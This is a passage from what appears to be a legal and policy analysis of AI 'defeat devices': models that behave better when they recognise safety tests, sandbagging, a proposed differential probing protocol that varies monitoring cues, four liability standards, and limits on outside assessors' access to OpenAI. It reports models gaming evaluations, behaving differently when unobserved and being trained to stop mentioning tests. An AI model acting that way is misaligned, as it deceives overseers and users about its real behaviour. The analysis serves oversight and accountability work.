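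According to the preprint, its definition excludes ordinary changes in the mix of inputs because no input property produces the change in behaviour. But in practice, some input property nearly always accompanies such a change. To exclude these cases, the definition would have to require that recognising a test causes the change in behaviour, which is the hardest of the four propositions to prove. Without that requirement, the definition resembles the Court of Justice's approach to thermal windows, which can be defeat devices without detecting a test.

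The requirement of concealment would encourage disclosure, but a developer could then keep selling a test-sensitive model as long as it published a warning. For example, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. A lawyer could argue that, because of this disclosure, the model had no defeat device.

### Reversed gaps and behaviour nobody designed

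OpenAI's coding models respected warnings more often in real use than in a safety test. The third condition of Ferrara's definition excludes this case because it requires a model to behave better in the test than in real use. That seems right for a rule against cheating, but the test was still misleading, and the definition provides no remedy for that.

Sandbagging also produces a lower score in the test, yet *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* includes it. Ferrara explains that the stated criterion can be approval for deployment, and a low score on a test of dangerous abilities helps a model pass. This is reasonable, but a regulator then has to write down what counts as passing before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, each side can later choose the criterion that puts the gap in the direction it wants.

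The definition doesn't require intent, so it covers both devices that an engineer planted and those that emerged during training. Ferrara classifies 19 of the preprint's 30 documented cases as emergent, but collected the cases to illustrate the categories, so they don't show how common either kind is. Without an intent requirement, an investigator can establish the behaviour first and look for who was responsible later, because measuring a gap in behaviour doesn't require knowing what the developer intended.

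*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* recommends strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for devices that someone deliberately engineered. It leaves to a later paper the question of who should be liable for a device that emerged without being designed. Nearly all the evidence about commercial models concerns behaviour that nobody is known to have designed, so the proposal does not settle who would be liable in the cases where a regulator would need it most.

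### The differential testing protocol

Ferrara also proposes a way to look for such devices, called Trigger-Axis-Aware Differential Probing. An investigator keeps the task the same and varies five kinds of clue, one at a time: the form of the prompt, technical data such as request headers, who the user seems to be, how closely the material resembles known benchmarks, and signs of monitoring. This produces five numbers, one for how much the behaviour changes with each kind of clue.

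Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of a set of requests. Changing the first four kinds of clue moves that rate by 1 to 3 percentage points, but removing signs of monitoring lowers it by 20 points. This pattern would suggest that the model responds to oversight. An outsider could run this test through a public interface, without the weights or the developer's help.

Nobody has validated the protocol, which the preprint describes as part of a research agenda. The preprint gives no threshold for how large or concentrated the changes must be. If an investigator tests five independent clues at the usual 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. A model's response to one kind of clue may also be appropriate, as when it gives a doctor more detail about drug doses than it gives a child.

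Ferrara acknowledges that the protocol would miss a device that responds to a sixth kind of clue, and that it doesn't show the mechanism inside the model. Because the protocol varies the test and doesn't measure real use, it can't establish the third condition by itself. Researchers could at least estimate its error rate by trying it on existing model organisms and on harmless models.

### What could make a developer answerable

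A developer could be held responsible for a model that behaves differently under test if it made the model that way on purpose, knew about the behaviour and hid it, or should have found out about it. A regulator would need different records to prove each of these.

Training records are the closest equivalent to Volkswagen's code as evidence. The clearest would show that a developer rewarded a model for behaving well when it recognised a test and for something else when it didn't. A record of training a model not to mention tests would also be useful evidence. Donnelly and colleagues did this to make their model organism. A commercial developer might do something similar to make answers tidier, so an investigator would also need messages or minutes showing the developer's reason.

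More often the records would be ambiguous. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* suggests three ways test-sensitive behaviour could emerge: training data contains a great deal about AI testing, training rewards whatever impresses evaluators, and developers keep revising their models to improve benchmark scores. The first is weak evidence of fault, because almost any large collection of web text contains such material. The third leaves more useful evidence. If a developer compared ten versions of a model and released the one with the best safety score, it may have selected partly for the ability to recognise the test. Choosing that version wouldn't be careless in itself, but it might be if the version had already scored worst on more realistic tests.

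Internal results can prove what the developer knew and when. A bad result from a steering experiment or a simulation matters much more if it came two weeks before release than two months after. An investigator would also want to know who saw the result, whether anyone proposed a better test, and why the developer released the model anyway.

On 12 November 2026, four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about AI to argue that they know they can't control their models. These warnings are good evidence that the companies' executives worry about AI in general, but they don't show that a particular company knew a particular test was misleading.

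Anthropic was more specific in its 2026 risk report, where it said that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic could therefore hardly claim that it had never thought of the problem, but a regulator would also struggle to accuse it of hiding something it had disclosed. If courts treat every such admission mainly as proof of guilt, other developers will disclose less.

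A developer that didn't know its model behaved differently under test may still have been negligent. German prosecutors fined Volkswagen for failing to supervise its staff, without proving that its directors knew about the code. In a similar case about a model, the question would be whether a competent developer would have run the missing test, which depends on what other developers were doing at the time.

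### Four possible standards

To address test-sensitive behaviour directly, a legislature or court could choose among at least four standards. They differ in what the regulator has to prove, so they shouldn't lead to the same penalty.

| Standard | What has to be shown | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the mechanism | How recognising a test changes the model's behaviour | The largest fines, or a criminal charge if a person also intended it |
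| Proof of a gap | That a gap of a stated size more likely than not exists | Corrected test results, a restriction on the model's use, or a fine if the developer was also at fault |
| A trigger that shifts the burden | That a measured gap exceeds a set limit | Requests for information, access to logs, a second test |
| A duty to keep tests informative | That the developer has not shown its tests predict real behaviour | An order to improve the tests, and a fine for ignoring it or reporting falsely |

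### Proof of the mechanism

The first standard would require roughly what Contag and colleagues found in Volkswagen's firmware, a traceable path from recognising the test to changing the behaviour. That evidence would rule out most innocent explanations, such as the test being easier than real use, and could justify a large financial penalty.

Nobody can yet produce this evidence for a large language model. Anthropic had full access to Sonnet 4.5, but its steering experiments could not rule out that the intervention had damaged the model's reasoning. An outside regulator would do no better. The standard would also give developers a reason to avoid studying their models' internals, because that research might produce the only evidence that could convict them.

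This standard still makes sense for criminal cases, where a mistake could send somebody to prison. Even a complete map of the mechanism wouldn't prove that a person intended it, so a prosecutor would also need messages, training records or witnesses. Deliberately swapping one model for another is the AI case most likely to meet the standard, because the swap happens outside the weights and somebody has to arrange it.

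### Proof of a gap

A regulator could instead have to prove only that, more likely than not, the model behaves differently in tests than in comparable real use. "More likely than not" is the usual standard of proof in civil cases. This requirement concerns what people using the model experience, and it applies whether or not anyone planned the difference.

The law would have to set a minimum gap between a model's failure rates in tests and in real use. With 100,000 independent conversations in each setting, rates of 1.00 percent in tests and 1.15 percent in real use would differ by more than three standard errors. The gap would almost certainly be real, but it would amount to only 15 more failures in every 10,000 conversations. A small gap in a severe harm could still matter more than a large gap in a mild one, so a single minimum wouldn't suit every test.

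Proving a gap between test results and real use also doesn't show what caused it. If real users ask harder questions than testers do, almost any model will do worse in real use, and punishing the developer would be unfair. It would still be reasonable to make the developer correct a misleading published safety score, whatever the cause. A fine should require more, such as proof that the developer knew about the gap or negligently failed to look for it.

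### A trigger that shifts the burden

Under US emissions rules, a high reading can shift the burden of proof to the car maker, and American courts have used statistics about juries in a similar way. For a model, the burden could shift if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between its behavior under test and in ordinary use lies above 2 percentage points. The developer would then have to explain the gap or show that the measurement was wrong.

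This has the advantage of putting the work on the party with the training records and the logs. But whether a rule based on uncertainty is triggered also depends on the size of the study. In the invented example with a 6-point gap, the interval from 25 scenarios on each side wouldn't trigger the rule, but the one from 125 would. A developer that ran its own comparison could avoid triggering the rule by using few scenarios, so the regulator would have to set a minimum number.

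The more serious problem is that an honest developer may be unable to explain why its model behaved differently under test. A car maker can ask its engineers why they chose a temperature threshold, but nobody chose a model's weights. If the developer had to prove the cause, shifting the burden of proof could make it liable even when it was not at fault. The rule would be fairer if the developer could satisfy it by producing its records, cooperating with a second test and fixing any problem that test confirmed.

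For the same reason, a trigger is a poor basis for a fine. EU courts apply the presumption of innocence in competition cases that can end in fines, and an AI company would surely argue for the same protection. A measured gap is much easier to defend as a reason to demand logs than as a reason to impose a fine.

### A duty to keep tests informative

Under the last standard, the developer would have to show that its safety tests still provide reliable evidence about real behaviour. The regulator wouldn't need to prove that a model recognises tests. The standard would also apply to tests that make a model look worse than it is, since these can mislead people too. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues more generally that policy can give developers a reason to reduce the problem and help them do so.

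Developers could support such a claim with forecasts like those Williams and colleagues made for OpenAI's models. A regulator could require every large developer to register its forecasts before a release and to explain any that are wrong by more than, say, a factor of ten. OpenAI would then have had to explain the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was off by a factor of about 21. Its explanation would have been acceptable, because most of that error came from the simulation.

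Forecasts can't cover very rare disasters, or harmful actions that a developer would never allow just to check a prediction. For these, the developer would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether models can tell a test from real work and whether its detection methods succeed on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave.

A developer could also comply formally without serving the duty's purpose. For instance, if the regulator asked that a model rarely mention tests, the developer could train it to stop mentioning them, which would make the results look better and the model harder to monitor. Asking for several kinds of evidence and letting outsiders repeat some of the work would make this harder, but would cost everyone more.

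Of the four standards, this is the closest to existing EU law, since the Code of Practice already calls for external validity. It is also the most useful before anyone has been hurt, because a regulator can order a better test without accusing the developer of cheating. But it doesn't replace the other standards, because a developer that shows its tests were reasonable may still have a model that behaves badly in use, and somebody may still have lied about it.

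### What outside assessors can see

All four standards depend on access to material that only developers have. On 16 November 2026, the day California sued it, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, and information from monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

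That would be far more than Apollo had when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 for a few days and declined to give an assessment. Apollo now has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. thezvi quotes the four claims Apollo will examine, including that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's controls and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. The claim about training bears directly on whether a developer is answerable for what its model learned.

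The other assignments are narrower. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks studying the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests. This work comes closest to checking whether those tests are informative. Goodfire will look at the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

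Assessors have considerably less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said it would be like that of employees. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An investigator would expect those messages to show who knew about a misleading test. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and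 that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The assessors also face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

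Suppose an OpenAI employee told Apollo that a safety test had stopped working months earlier. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo couldn't verify it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its findings. That report would be of little use to a court, but a regulator could cite it when requesting the relevant records. A state attorney general could also subpoena them, since confidentiality agreements don't normally protect documents from a subpoena.

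Outsiders given more access may still not understand what they see. When METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones noted. Someone would have to check that kind of evidence by hand before a regulator based a fine on it.

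thezvi points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Under SB 53, that is one of the main things California would have to prove. The assessors' reports may therefore be more useful for judging OpenAI's tests than for showing that the company broke the law. The Commission doesn't need OpenAI's agreement to send its own experts under Article 92, but by early December it had confirmed only that it was reading the companies' replies.
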